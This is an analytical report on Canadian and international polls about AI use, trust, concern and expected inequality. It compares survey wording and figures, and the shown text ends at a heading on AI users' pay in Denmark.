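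In polls, people report high satisfaction with their own experience of AI but are more negative about its effects on society. The Angus Reid Group makes the same distinction in its commentary on its February results, describing AI as useful to people personally, because it saves time and simplifies decisions, while its risks to society feel harder to control.

The two questions about whether AI will make life easier can be fairly compared over time because they used the same wording and panel. Agreement rose from 31% to 35% in under four months, more than chance would normally produce, while the share who expected misinformation to become a major challenge stayed at 95%. Canadians were slowly seeing more benefits in AI without becoming less afraid of the harms.

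Daily Hive's *Most B.C. residents feel AI risks outweigh benefits and worry about discrimination* (2026) reports on a provincial survey from the same month as the institute's July poll. That survey also found that more people in British Columbia were using AI, but that most thought its risks outweighed its benefits and did not trust it to avoid discrimination.

### Yes to AI diagnosis, no to American tools

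A health survey published in October 2026 is harder to interpret. Richardson (2026) reported in *Canadians embrace AI in health care, but not U.S.-based tools, survey finds* that strong majorities of Canadians supported AI that helps doctors diagnose illnesses and reduces wait times, but more than two-thirds were uncomfortable with the health system using AI tools based in the United States.

If a "strong majority" means at least 60%, then at least 27% of respondents both supported AI in diagnosis and objected to American tools, because the two shares add up to at least 127%. The real overlap is probably much larger. These people may not be skeptical about AI itself, since they think it works well enough to help diagnose disease and want hospitals to use it. They object to where the tool comes from, and presumably to who could get hold of their medical records.

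None of the four attitudes covers distrust of the people and governments that control AI, which also appears in other polls. When Research Co. asked Canadians whom they trusted to develop and manage AI, doctors and nurses came first at 61%, ahead of technology executives at 40% and business executives at 30%. In early 2025 only 33% of Canadians trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 57% trusted the European Union, according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025).

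The support for AI in diagnosis can also be reconciled with the institute's October finding that most users distrust AI on health. That finding was about information people get directly from a chatbot, whereas in the health survey the AI helps a doctor, who can catch its mistakes and is responsible for the result.

Some of the skepticism about AI recorded in polls may therefore be distrust of American technology companies, which Canadian ownership or local data storage could reduce. Neither would do much to reassure people who worry about job losses or weaker thinking, since a Canadian AI could cause both.

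### Canada and other countries

In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries the same question, so their answers can be compared. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *How People Around the World View AI* gives the median for each answer, which is the middle value when the countries are ranked by the share of people who chose it.

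| Country | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% |
| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% |
| Median of 25 countries | 34% | 42% | 16% |

Canada had the sixth-highest share of people who were mainly concerned, behind the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. It had the lowest share who were mainly excited, but the United States, Brazil and Greece were only one percentage point higher, a gap too small to distinguish them from Canada.

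This result is also a check on the institute's polls, because Pew interviewed Canadians by telephone instead of relying on the volunteers in the Angus Reid Forum. Pew still found five Canadians mainly concerned for every one mainly excited, which suggests that the skepticism in the institute's polls is not just a product of who joins its panel. But because Pew offered a middle answer, the concerned fell short of a majority, and 54% of Canadians felt at least as much excitement as concern.

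Canada ranked even higher for worry in a newer comparison, Ipsos' annual AI Monitor, published in June 2026. Global News' *Canada’s AI strategy to be released as survey suggests public trust gap* reported that AI made 67% of Canadians nervous, the highest share in 32 countries and 17 points above the average. Only 26% were excited about products and services that use AI, five points fewer than a year earlier. Canada also had the lowest share of people who expected AI to improve their country's economy (14%) or job market (11%) in the next three to five years.

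Canada came first for nervousness in the Ipsos survey but sixth for concern in Pew's. Much of the gap comes from the questions. Ipsos reported nervousness and excitement separately, so a person who felt both could count towards both. Pew put such people in the middle group. If that group is added to the mainly concerned, 90% of Canadians felt at least as much concern as excitement, the highest figure in Pew's survey, followed by the United States at 88%.

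The fall in excitement that Ipsos found is consistent with the rise in the number of Canadians who think AI will make life easier, because people can find a tool both more useful and less exciting as they get used to it.

A third international study, by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including 1,025 in Canada. KPMG (2025) reported that Canadians' trust in AI systems was among the lowest in the world and that Canada ranked 44th for AI training and literacy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly reports lower expectations and more skepticism in North America and Europe than in Southeast Asia. It draws on the Ipsos, Pew and KPMG surveys, so it is not separate evidence.

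The contrast with Asia is less clear than such summaries suggest. Indonesia was the only Southeast Asian country in Pew's survey, and 14% of Indonesians were mainly excited about AI, slightly below the median. In India only 19% were mainly concerned, but 26% gave no answer and 35% had heard nothing about AI, so the low level of concern may mean that many people have no opinion yet.

Among wealthy English-speaking countries, Canada looks ordinary. More recent American polls show a public at least as uneasy. In late June 2026, 52% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and 9% were more excited. These results had changed almost not at all since the year before, so most of the rise in concern happened earlier. In October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported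 a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow.

The closest Canadian figure is from Research Co., which found that 62% wanted to slow AI development or abandon it. The two results are similar, but the polls were taken more than a year apart, and it is easier to say that AI is moving too fast than to call for slowing it down.

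Many people who tell pollsters that AI worries them evidently worry more about other things. The British research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Canada, about their top concerns for the next five years. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third included AI development, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security.

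KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) attributes Canada's low trust in AI to growing uncertainty and "a gap in public understanding". KPMG advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in presenting low trust as a problem that training would solve. Pew's figures give its explanation mixed support. More people in France, Germany and Japan than in Canada had heard a lot about AI, and fewer were mainly concerned, as KPMG's explanation would predict. But Americans, Australians and Italians had also heard more about AI than Canadians had, and they were more concerned. These figures make it unlikely that Canadians are skeptical simply because they haven't heard enough about AI, but they don't rule out that training would help, since people can hear a lot about AI without knowing how to use it.

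## Who uses AI, and whether use reduces concern

Estimates of how many people in Canada use AI ranged from 30% to 78% between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Use grew over those months, but most of the spread comes from what each pollster counted as use. Definitions also matter for the July survey's main contrast, between rising use and persistent worry, because "use" and "worry" each cover several things that can change separately.

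### What counts as using AI

Surveys that ask about a longer period should count more users. At Christmas, someone who tried ChatGPT once in August has used AI in the past year but not in the past three months. Social Media Lab's *Two-thirds of Canadians have experimented with generative AI* counts anyone who has ever tried it. For *AI and Chat Use*, Jedwab and Cukier (2026) instead asked how often people used AI tools. In their April 2026 survey of 1,700 members of Leger's online panel, 45% said at least weekly, 26% rarely and 28% never.

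Two surveys differ widely on how many people use AI, and the periods they asked about can't explain the gap. *Trends in Internet Use and Attitudes* (2026), from CIRA, the organisation that manages the .ca domain, reports that 46% of 2,000 adult internet users surveyed in March and April 2026 said they had used generative AI in the past year. In February, the Angus Reid Group had put use at 70% over the previous three months alone. Anyone who used AI in those three months had also used it in the past year, so CIRA's figure should have been higher.

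The wording is a more likely cause. CIRA asked about "a generative AI tool or platform" after a definition that mentioned generating code and summarizing data. The Angus Reid Group described entering a query and getting an output, and someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes may more easily see that this description includes them. Jedwab and Cukier's results also imply that about 70% use AI at least occasionally, and their respondents came from a different panel, so CIRA's 46% is probably too low.

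For some groups, the share who use AI depends heavily on whether use at work is counted. Statistics Canada asks workers whether they have used generative AI in their main job or business in the past 12 months. Hahmann and Lovei reported that 17% said yes in the autumn of 2024 and 30% in June and July 2025. By March 2026 the share was just over one in three, according to Global News' *1 in 3 Canadian workers have used generative AI tools, StatCan says* (2026). These figures exclude students without jobs, retired people and workers' use of AI at home.

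Figures for use at work can miss much of young people's AI use. Only 10% of workers aged 15 to 24 had used generative AI at work in the 2024–25 survey, but 69% of 18- to 24-year-olds told Jedwab and Cukier that they used AI at least weekly. The dates and age bands differ, but the gap is probably mainly because many young people work in shops and restaurants and use AI for school or in their own time. In the Statistics Canada survey, 5% of workers in accommodation and food services and 9% of those in retail had used generative AI at work.

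About 12% of Canadian businesses reported using AI in the year to the second quarter of 2025, roughly half the average share of workers who did (22%). Hahmann and Lovei suggest that some workers adopt AI without waiting for their employers. That is plausible, but the two figures could differ even if every worker followed company policy, because a bank with 50,000 employees counts as one business.

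The highest estimates include AI that works in the background. The consulting firm EY (2026) reported that 78% of Canadians had used AI for "energy and mobility", which covers route planning, travel planning and managing energy use at home. A driver who follows a phone's directions could count as an AI user without ever typing a prompt.

| Survey | What counted as use | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
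| Hahmann and Lovei, June–July 2025 | Generative AI in a worker's main job | 12 months | 30% |
| Angus Reid Institute, October 2025 | Prompting an AI platform, personal use only | 3 months | 65% |
| Angus Reid Group, October 2025 | Prompting an AI platform, work or personal | 3 months | 68% |
| Angus Reid Group, February 2026 | Prompting an AI platform, work or personal | 3 months | 70% |
| CIRA, March–April 2026 | A generative AI tool or platform | 12 months | 46% |
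| Jedwab and Cukier, April 2026 | AI tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot | At least weekly | 45% |
| EY, published May 2026 | AI in travel, route planning or home energy | Not stated | 78% |

A pollster can reduce the ambiguity by defining its terms. The research group Epoch AI (2026) told American respondents at the start of an October poll that "AI service" meant consumer products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It also defined "personal use" and asked about the past seven days, which people can remember better than a year.

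### More frequent use, but few new users

The Angus Reid Institute's rise from 10% to 16% in use several times a day is consistent with the company's rise from 14% to 18%, which ended in February and appears to include use at work. In October the institute's figure was about 70% of the company's. If that ratio held, the company's 18% in February would mean about 13% for personal use alone. Personal use several times a day would then have risen fairly steadily, from 10% in October to 13% in February and 16% in July, or less than a point a month.

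Counting use at work raises frequent use of AI proportionally much more than use of any kind. The share who had used AI at all in October rises only from 65% to 68%, because most people who use AI at work also use it at home. The share who used it several times a day rises from 10% to 14%, presumably because office jobs provide many occasions to ask a chatbot something. Someone who uses AI often at work but rarely at home would therefore count as a frequent user in the company's figures but not in the institute's.

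Between October and February, the share using AI at all rose only from 68% to 70%, so most of the growth in frequent use must have come from people who already used it. About 21% of users used AI several times a day in October, and about 26% did in February. The share who used it exactly once a day stayed at about 6%, which suggests that as some people moved up from weekly to daily use, others moved from daily use to several times a day.

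Despite more frequent use, few users considered themselves experts. In February, 57% of personal users said they used AI in very basic ways, for simple questions and answers, and only 12% felt highly skilled or confident with advanced prompting.

The number of users could still have grown by July. In February, 27% of people who didn't use AI personally said they were likely to consider starting within three months. If all of them had started, the share of personal users would have risen by about nine points. People often don't act on such intentions, though. Neither VOCM's *Majority of Canadians Asked in Recent Survey Skeptical of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) nor 华侨网 reported what share of respondents used AI at all in July.

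### Income, education and age

In October 2025, 45% of lower-income Canadians had not used AI for personal purposes in three months, compared with 27% of those with household incomes above $100,000. The Angus Reid Institute also found that 24% of people with household incomes below $50,000 used it several times a week, compared with 27% of those between $50,000 and $99,000 and 39% of those above that. The divide in frequent use was therefore mainly between the highest-income third or so of respondents and everyone else.

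These figures don't isolate the effect of income. Retired people often have modest incomes, and older Canadians use AI less. Among those over 54, 41% of men and 52% of women had not used it personally. University graduates also earn more on average. The institute didn't publish a comparison of richer and poorer people of the same age and education, but age and education probably account for a good deal of the income gap. The gap was even wider for use at work, which is easier to explain because well-paid jobs more often involve a computer.

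Hahmann and Lovei separated some of these influences. In their data, 37% of workers with a bachelor's degree or higher had used generative AI at work, compared with 7% of those with a high school diploma or less. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how strongly one characteristic is related to an outcome among people who are alike on the other characteristics in the analysis. It expresses the result as an odds ratio. The odds are the share of people who did something divided by the share who did not, so they are 37/63, or 0.59, for graduates and 7/93, or 0.075, for the least educated group. Graduates' odds were therefore nearly eight times as high.

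Once Hahmann and Lovei controlled for industry, occupation, the skill level of the job, firm size, age, gender and region, the ratio fell to 2.2 for a bachelor's degree and 3.1 for a graduate degree. Much of the original gap came from the jobs graduates do, but even among people in broadly similar jobs, graduates were clearly more likely to use AI. The occupational categories were wide, so some of the remaining gap may reflect different tasks.

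The educational divide is smaller outside work. Jedwab and Cukier found that 60% of university-educated Canadians used AI at least weekly, compared with 37% of college-educated Canadians and 38% of those with high school or less, so a college education seems to make no difference here.

Men and women were equally likely to have used generative AI at work, at 22% each, partly because more men work in trades and manufacturing, where hardly anyone uses it. Within health care and social assistance, 21% of men had used it, compared with 13% of women.

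Newcomers to Canada were among the heaviest users in Jedwab and Cukier's survey, with 77% using AI at least weekly. Many of them are probably young, and many need translation. People whose first language was neither English nor French were the most likely to say that AI translation helped them learn a language. AI use therefore doesn't simply rise with social advantage, and whether unequal use widens income gaps is a separate question.

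### People who do not know they are using AI

In the July survey, people with higher incomes or a university education were more likely to report actively using AI, while others were more likely to report passive exposure to it. A commenter on Global News's story about workers complained of such exposure, saying that AI "pops up when you use the computer".

The same person can have both active and passive contact with AI. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT all day also sees AI summaries in her search results, probably more of them than someone who rarely goes online. A respondent who describes her exposure as passive is saying that she rarely prompts AI herself. The July result therefore does not show that poorer Canadians see more AI-generated material than richer ones.

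Statistics Canada's survey suggests that many workers use AI without recognising it. Only 11% said they had used natural language processing at work, although the questionnaire gave autocomplete, language checking and translation as examples. Many workers rarely type, but autocomplete and spelling suggestions come with ordinary office software and phones, so many of the other 89% had very likely used them too. In CIRA's 2026 survey, 6% of respondents did not know whether they had used a generative AI tool in the past year.

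Using AI is becoming harder to distinguish from searching the web. Among people who told CIRA they used generative AI, the share who used it as a search engine rose from 35% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. Some of them opened ChatGPT instead of Google. Others may have typed an ordinary search and read the AI answer at the top of the page, which not everyone would call using AI.

This could distort comparisons between groups. If graduates and non-graduates saw the same number of AI summaries but graduates noticed more of them, a survey would show a difference in exposure when the groups differed only in recognition. People who know little about AI could also overreport active use, if they count any clever software as a chatbot. EY's approach of naming particular activities helps because most people know whether they have planned a route on a phone, but the pollster then has to decide which activities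 involve AI.

Passive exposure at work can have more serious consequences than seeing a search summary. One worker in six told Statistics Canada that automated software or computer procedures had set their pace of work in the past year. Among people who worked with automated storage and retrieval systems, such as those in warehouses, the share was 42%. Not all of that software is AI, but for these workers, more familiarity with automation means less control over their day, and there is no reason to expect it to reassure them.

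### Familiarity is not the same as use

VOCM listed among the survey's key findings that "familiarity with AI does not necessarily ease concern", and cited the 41% who worried about critical thinking. But the 41% is a share of all respondents, not just those familiar with AI. 华侨网 went further, concluding that because most respondents knew at least something about AI, their doubts did not come from unfamiliarity.

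People who know more about AI could be less skeptical of it even if most Canadians are familiar with AI and most are skeptical. Suppose that 80 of 100 people know something about AI and 60 of the 100 are skeptical. The skeptics could be all 20 people who know nothing about AI and 40 of the 80 who know something, so skepticism would be 100% in the first group and 50% in the second. To show whether familiarity goes with less skepticism, the institute would have to report skepticism separately for people who know AI well and people who do not. It may have done so in its July release, but neither news account gives those figures.

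The word "familiarity" is also a problem, because it can mean something other than use. In the company's February survey, 15% of people called themselves "very familiar" with AI, meaning that they knew a lot about it and actively followed developments. Another 63% said they were somewhat familiar and 22% not very familiar. These answers measure how much people think they know about AI. A daily user may follow no AI news, and someone who reads every article about AI and layoffs might be very familiar with it, refuse to use it and be more worried than most.

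The institute reported in October that at least three in ten users who called themselves very familiar with AI distrusted its information on each of the four subjects surveyed. This is enough to support "not necessarily", since it shows that knowing a lot about AI does not guarantee trust. It does not show whether people who are very familiar with AI trust it more than others do, but the company's later figures suggest that frequent users, at least, trust it a good deal more.

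### Trust in the tool and expectations for society

The Angus Reid Group's *Canadians & AI: Trust and Regulation* reported that 54% of Canadians trusted AI-generated information, while 77% of those who used AI at least weekly trusted AI platforms. A little under half of respondents used AI that often. If these figures come from comparable questions put to the whole sample, only about a third of less frequent users and non-users trusted AI, more than 40 points below weekly users.

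The company headed this finding "AI Trust Increases with Usage Frequency". Yet Eliopoulos, the company executive, wrote that concern in the same round of interviews remained elevated even among frequent users, "suggesting that familiarity alone is not reducing skepticism". Both statements can be true, because people can trust AI's answers and still worry about its effects on society. Eliopoulos gave no figures for frequent users' concern, so readers cannot tell whether these users were as worried as everyone else or somewhat less worried.

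Trust also depends on the task. In August 2025, 64% of Canadians told Leger they would trust AI with simple household tasks, up 11 points from March, but only 36% would rely on it for health advice. In the same survey, 83% feared that society would become too dependent on AI. Growing trust could add to that fear, since people tend to depend on tools that work.

The share of people who trust AI also depends on the answers a pollster offers. Jedwab and Cukier let people say that they trusted AI's accuracy about half the time, and 36% did. Another 33% trusted it most of the time or completely, and 31% trusted it a little or not at all. If the middle group had been forced to choose and had split evenly, about 51% would have counted as trusting AI, close to the company's 54%.

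EY measured a different attitude, which it calls acceptance. It found that people who already use AI are much more open than non-users to letting it make decisions on their behalf, and concluded that "exposure — not persuasion" is the strongest driver of acceptance. Only 13% of Canadians had used such autonomous AI in the previous six months, and people were most comfortable with it for easily reversed decisions like redeeming loyalty points. In the same study, 72% said human oversight was essential even when AI performs accurately, so people can accept AI making some decisions and still want it supervised.

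Younger adults use AI more than older people do, but in the institute's May poll they were the most likely to disagree strongly that AI is a force for good in society. When Jedwab and Cukier asked a month earlier about "ChatGPT or similar AI use", 24% of people aged 18 to 24 called it mostly beneficial, compared with 7% of those aged 75 and over. Young people appear to be more positive about using AI but more hostile to its role in society, although the two surveys used different panels and age bands.

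### Why users look calmer

Jedwab and Cukier provide the clearest Canadian evidence that AI use and opinions of AI are related. Their published figures, which are easy to misread, show how often people with each opinion use AI. For example, 49% of those who think AI is mostly beneficial use it daily. Combining these percentages with the size of each opinion group gives a more useful comparison between the opinions of frequent and infrequent users.

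| How often they use AI | Mostly beneficial | Mixed | Mostly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| Weekly | 23% | 74% | 4% |
| Rarely | 9% | 71% | 21% |
| Never | 2% | 58% | 40% |

The pattern is very strong, but most daily users still see risks as well as benefits. Jedwab and Cukier wrote in their heading for these results that greater use "results in" greater perceived benefits, but a survey taken at a single moment cannot establish that. People who expect AI to be useful are more likely to try it and keep using it than people who think it harmful. Another factor, such as having a job in which AI works well, could also lead people both to use AI more and to see more benefits in it. EY's conclusion about exposure has the same weakness because it also compares users with non-users. EY also advises companies on adopting AI, so it stands to benefit from a finding that exposure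 leads people to accept AI.

In an invented example, 30 of 100 people are heavy AI users and 70 are light users. Eighteen of the heavy users (60%) and 56 of the light users (80%) are worried, 74 in total. If 20 typical light users, 16 of them worried, become heavy users without changing their minds, the total stays at 74. The worried share rises to 68% among heavy users and remains 80% among light users.

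| | Heavy users | Worried | Light users | Worried | All worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 18 (60%) | 70 | 56 (80%) | 74 |
| After | 50 | 34 (68%) | 50 | 40 (80%) | 74 |

Heavy users are still less likely than light users to be worried (68% compared with 80%), although using AI more has not made anyone less worried. Heavy use has not made people more anxious either, even though the share of heavy users who are worried rose from 60% to 68%.

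But the people who take up AI are probably not typical. If the 20 had included all 14 light users who were not worried, worry among heavy users would have fallen to 48%, and every remaining light user would have been worried. The gap between the groups would have grown from 20 points to 52, again without anyone changing their mind.

Among people who told CIRA they had not used generative AI, the share who gave distrust as a reason rose from 30% in 2024 to 37% in 2026. Over the same period, non-users fell from 76% to 48% of the sample, so people who stayed away out of distrust fell from about 23% to about 18% of all respondents. The less distrustful non-users had apparently been quicker to start using AI, leaving a more distrustful group, so the rise among non-users doesn't show that opposition hardened.

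The example also shows why a real calming effect would be hard to detect. If the 20 new heavy users became as calm as the original ones, 12 of them would worry instead of 16. The total number of worried people would fall only from 74 to 70, because the other 80 people had not changed. In the institute's polls, frequent use rose by six points. Even if becoming a frequent user lowered a person's chance of worrying by 20 percentage points, national concern would fall by little more than one point, which is too small a change for polls of this size to detect. The fact that unease persisted between October and July is therefore very weak evidence that use does not reduce concern.

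CIRA's longer series is a somewhat better test because reported use grew much more, from 16% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and 46% in 2026. If becoming a user made a person 20 points less likely to be concerned, overall concern would have fallen by about six points. Instead, the share concerned about the development of generative AI rose from 51% to 54% and then 56%. This rise was matched mostly by a fall in "don't know" answers, from 10% to 6%, while the share who were not concerned stayed at 17%. On balance, people who formed an opinion during those two years seem to have become worried.

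This counts against the idea that familiarity alone will remove the public's doubts, but it doesn't rule out that using AI reduces concern. News about layoffs and deepfakes could have raised concern among everyone while use lowered it slightly among users. CIRA also changed the wording of its question about use during the series, so use may have grown less than the figures suggest. Excitement rose from 17% to 27% in the first year and then levelled off at 26%, even though use kept growing.

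### Following the same people

Each of the institute's polls samples mostly different members of the Angus Reid Forum, so the polls can show that more people use AI but not whether or how people's opinions changed after they started using it. To measure that, pollsters would need to interview the same people at least twice, in a longitudinal (or panel) study.

Suppose the pollster interviewed 100 light users, then interviewed them again a year later and found that 20 had become heavy users, 13 of whom were worried. If the same 13 had been worried in the first interview, the 20 were already calmer than most light users, and heavier use had changed nothing. If 16 had been worried, at least three people had stopped worrying. The pollster would next look at the 80 who remained light users. If worry had fallen just as much among them, the cause was probably something that affected everyone, such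 as a year with less bad news about AI.

The same interviews could also show that some people became worried first and then used AI less. In a single survey, these people would appear only as worried light users, and their answers would seem to support the claim that lack of experience causes concern.

Published tables that break down opinions by AI use at two dates help in part. In the United States, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports attitudes by how much people use AI, for about 1,300 adults in February and March and a similar number in June and July. But the people in each usage group can change between the two dates, as they did in the invented example. To separate changes of mind from changes of group, researchers need to link each person's earlier and later answers.

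Linked answers still wouldn't show whether using AI reduces concern, because people choose when to start using it. A better job, for example, may lead someone both to start using AI and to feel more hopeful about the future. An experiment could deal with this by randomly choosing some people to receive a subscription and training while the rest wait. Any later difference between the two groups, beyond what chance would produce, would come from the offer. The researchers would need to measure trust in AI's answers separately from expectations for society. They would also need to choose the training carefully, because a lesson on how chatbots produce made-up facts would teach people more about AI and, if it worked, make them trust it less.

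## Whether AI increases inequality, as most respondents expect

In the July survey, 68% of respondents disagreed that everyone has the same opportunity to benefit from AI, and 56% said AI was more likely to create inequality in society. The evidence so far supports the view about opportunity better than the one about inequality. Canadians use AI unequally, but the most careful study of AI users' pay found no effect. However, respondents were predicting future inequality, and the study's pay records stop at the end of 2024, when AI was much less capable than it is now.

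### Four kinds of inequality

People who worry about AI and inequality can have at least four different things in mind.

| Kind of inequality | Example | July result it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI tools | One student has a laptop and a paid subscription, and another shares a phone | 68% |
| Gains from using them | Two shopkeepers ask a chatbot for advice, and only one can tell which advice is good | 68% |
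| Wages | AI raises lawyers' pay and lowers receptionists' pay | 56% |
| Workers' and owners' incomes | A company replaces staff with software, and its shareholders keep the savings | 56% |

AI can reduce some kinds of inequality while increasing others. If a free chatbot lets novices do an expert's work, access and performance become more equal, but incomes may become less equal if the employer then hires fewer experts and passes the savings to shareholders.

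As VOCM worded it, the 68% rejected the idea that everyone has "the same opportunity to benefit" from AI. A single exception is enough to reject that idea, so someone who thinks of a grandfather without a computer can reject it and still expect AI to do most people good. The 56% result concerns "inequality in society", which most people probably take to mean gaps in income and wealth, though some respondents may have thought of access or discrimination.

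The shares of respondents who rejected the claim about equal opportunity and who said AI was more likely to create inequality add up to 124%, so at least 24% gave both answers. But at least 12% gave only the first answer. They may think AI will leave existing gaps about the same.

### The "prosperity gap"

In October 2025, 78% of respondents told the Angus Reid Institute that AI would create a prosperity gap between people who are comfortable using it and people who are not. These two groups are not necessarily the rich and the poor. A retired dentist may be wealthy and uncomfortable with AI, while a student with little money may use it all day. If AI raised the student's income but not the dentist's, it would favour people who are comfortable using it, as respondents expected, but it would also make incomes more equal.

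The format could also produce both results without anyone changing their mind. Respondents had to agree or disagree in October, while in July 37% apparently chose neither equality nor inequality. Suppose the institute had put the October statement to the July respondents. If the 56% who chose inequality had all agreed, along with about three in five of those who chose neither, the total would again have been 78%. It would not be surprising if that many undecided people agreed with a statement a pollster put to them. Worry may have fallen, risen or stayed the same between the two polls, and only a repeated question could show which.

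### Why unequal use could widen gaps

Better-off people use AI more. The usual argument for expecting AI to widen the gap between rich and poor is that this use makes them more productive and eventually raises their earnings, while nothing else about AI helps poorer people enough to make up the difference.

Canadian surveys support the claim that people with higher incomes use AI more. In October, 39% of people with household incomes above $100,000 used AI for personal purposes several times a week, compared with 24% of those below $50,000. Whether this widens the income gap depends on how much users in each group gain. If frequent use raised each user's income by 5%, average income would rise by 1.95% in the higher-income group and 1.2% in the lower-income group, so the gap would widen. If lower-income users gained 10% while higher-income users still gained 5%, the lower-income group's average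 would rise by 2.4%, and the gap would narrow in percentage terms. That gap would stay the same if lower-income users gained about 1.6 times as large a percentage as higher-income users.

The income gap in dollars could still grow, because a 1.95% gain on an income of $150,000 is about $2,900, while a 2.4% gain on $40,000 is less than $1,000.

Use at work is more uneven. According to Statistics Canada figures in Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?*, 65.6% of workers in professional, scientific and technical services used generative AI at work in the year to March 2026, compared with 16.3% in accommodation and food services. For the average gain per worker to be the same in both industries, cooks and hotel clerks who use AI would have to gain about four times as much as engineers and consultants who use it.

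### Who gains most from the same tool

In several workplace experiments, the weakest workers gained the most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant trained on the conversations of successful agents. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, newer and less-skilled agents became substantially better at solving customers' problems, while the assistant did not significantly help the most skilled. The weaker agents also began to write more like the stronger ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, says the earlier result is consistent with AI spreading the practices of more capable workers.

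*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI in a university course, lists other cases in which AI helped weaker or less experienced workers more. Inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. ChatGPT narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers on professional writing tasks, and AI did the same for management consultants on tasks it could do well.

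The same paper lists cases where AI widened gaps or did harm. On a task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it reached the right answer less often than those who didn't. In another case, entrepreneurs in Kenya received open-ended business advice from AI and had to decide for themselves which advice to follow. According to the paper, AI evens out performance when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or when its output is reliably good, but people with better judgment have the advantage when users must judge the output themselves.

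This suggests that experiments in call centres are a poor guide to how most Canadians use AI. The support agents used an assistant that their employer had chosen and tested. Like the Kenyan entrepreneurs, someone who asks a chatbot at home about a lease or a rash has no supervisor to check the answer.

AI's effect on productivity can vary with education as well as experience. In a randomized experiment, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, found that AI narrowed the productivity gap between people with more and less education. The gap remained when participants then did an exercise without AI. AI had helped the less-educated participants do the task but had not taught them to do it alone, so they would lose the benefit if they lost access to the tool.

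### Why early experiments may mislead

In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger questions whether narrower performance gaps reduce economic inequality. One good reason for doubt is that these experiments mostly compare people who do the same job, while much of a country's inequality is between jobs, such as support agent and surgeon. Another is that better performance doesn't guarantee better pay. If a novice with AI is nearly as good as a veteran, the company could raise the novice's wage or stop paying extra for experience.

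The effect may also reverse as AI improves. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) models workers who can either do a task themselves or hand it to a machine. In many of the cases it studies, inequality first falls and then rises as the technology improves.

An invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a lawyer's output is her drafting skill multiplied by her judgment. A novice scores 2 for drafting and 4 for judgment, and an expert scores 6 and 8. Each lets AI do the drafting if it drafts at least as well as she does.

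| AI's drafting skill | Novice's output | Expert's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 48 | 40 |
| 6 | 24 | 48 | 24 |
| 12 | 48 | 96 | 48 |

AI that drafts as well as an expert helps a novice but not the expert, so the gap in their output shrinks. Once AI drafts better than both, it also helps the expert, who gains more because she has better judgment. The absolute gap ends up wider than it was without AI, although the expert now produces only twice as much as the novice instead of six times as much.

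Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond published the first version of their study in 2023, so the AI assistant they studied was much weaker than the AI of 2026. Their results may describe the phase in which the gap shrinks. The example of the two lawyers leaves out the possibility that AI later takes over the judgment too. The expert would then lose their advantage, and both lawyers might lose their jobs.

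### The Sierra Leone trial

A recent trial in schools found that stronger students gained more. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI, 2026) describes the trial, which tested Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, among 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. In each school and grade, researchers randomly assigned half of the mathematics classes to use the feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned and led the lessons, and students shared devices in pairs. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, tested all the students before and after.

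Classes that used Gemini improved by 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, a gain that would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could have been very small or nearly twice the estimate.

The benefit was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation higher a student's starting score was. If that relationship was linear, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 from the lessons and one who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06, so the lessons widened the gap between them by 0.39. The estimated benefit would then reach zero at about 1.3 standard deviations below average, and roughly the weakest tenth of students would have gained nothing.

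The result fits the explanation in *Verified, not generated*. Guided Learning is designed to make students think, and Gemini mostly asked questions, giving direct solutions in only about 2% of its messages. Questions are more useful to a student who knows enough to answer them. Google & Fab AI suspect that weak reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation held back the students who started behind.

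Google was testing its own product, which is a reason to be cautious about the average gain. But it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the unequal benefit, which was an unwelcome result. Google DeepMind's Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, acknowledged the "achievement gap" and called for tools that give the most help to the students who need it most.

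The gap between students grew within these classrooms. But students in Sierra Leone have far fewer qualified teachers than students in rich countries such as Canada, so the lessons may have slightly narrowed the gap between the two groups. The trial measured eight weeks of mathematics, not later income, so it is only indirect evidence about the inequality that most July respondents expected.

### What happened to AI users' pay in Denmark

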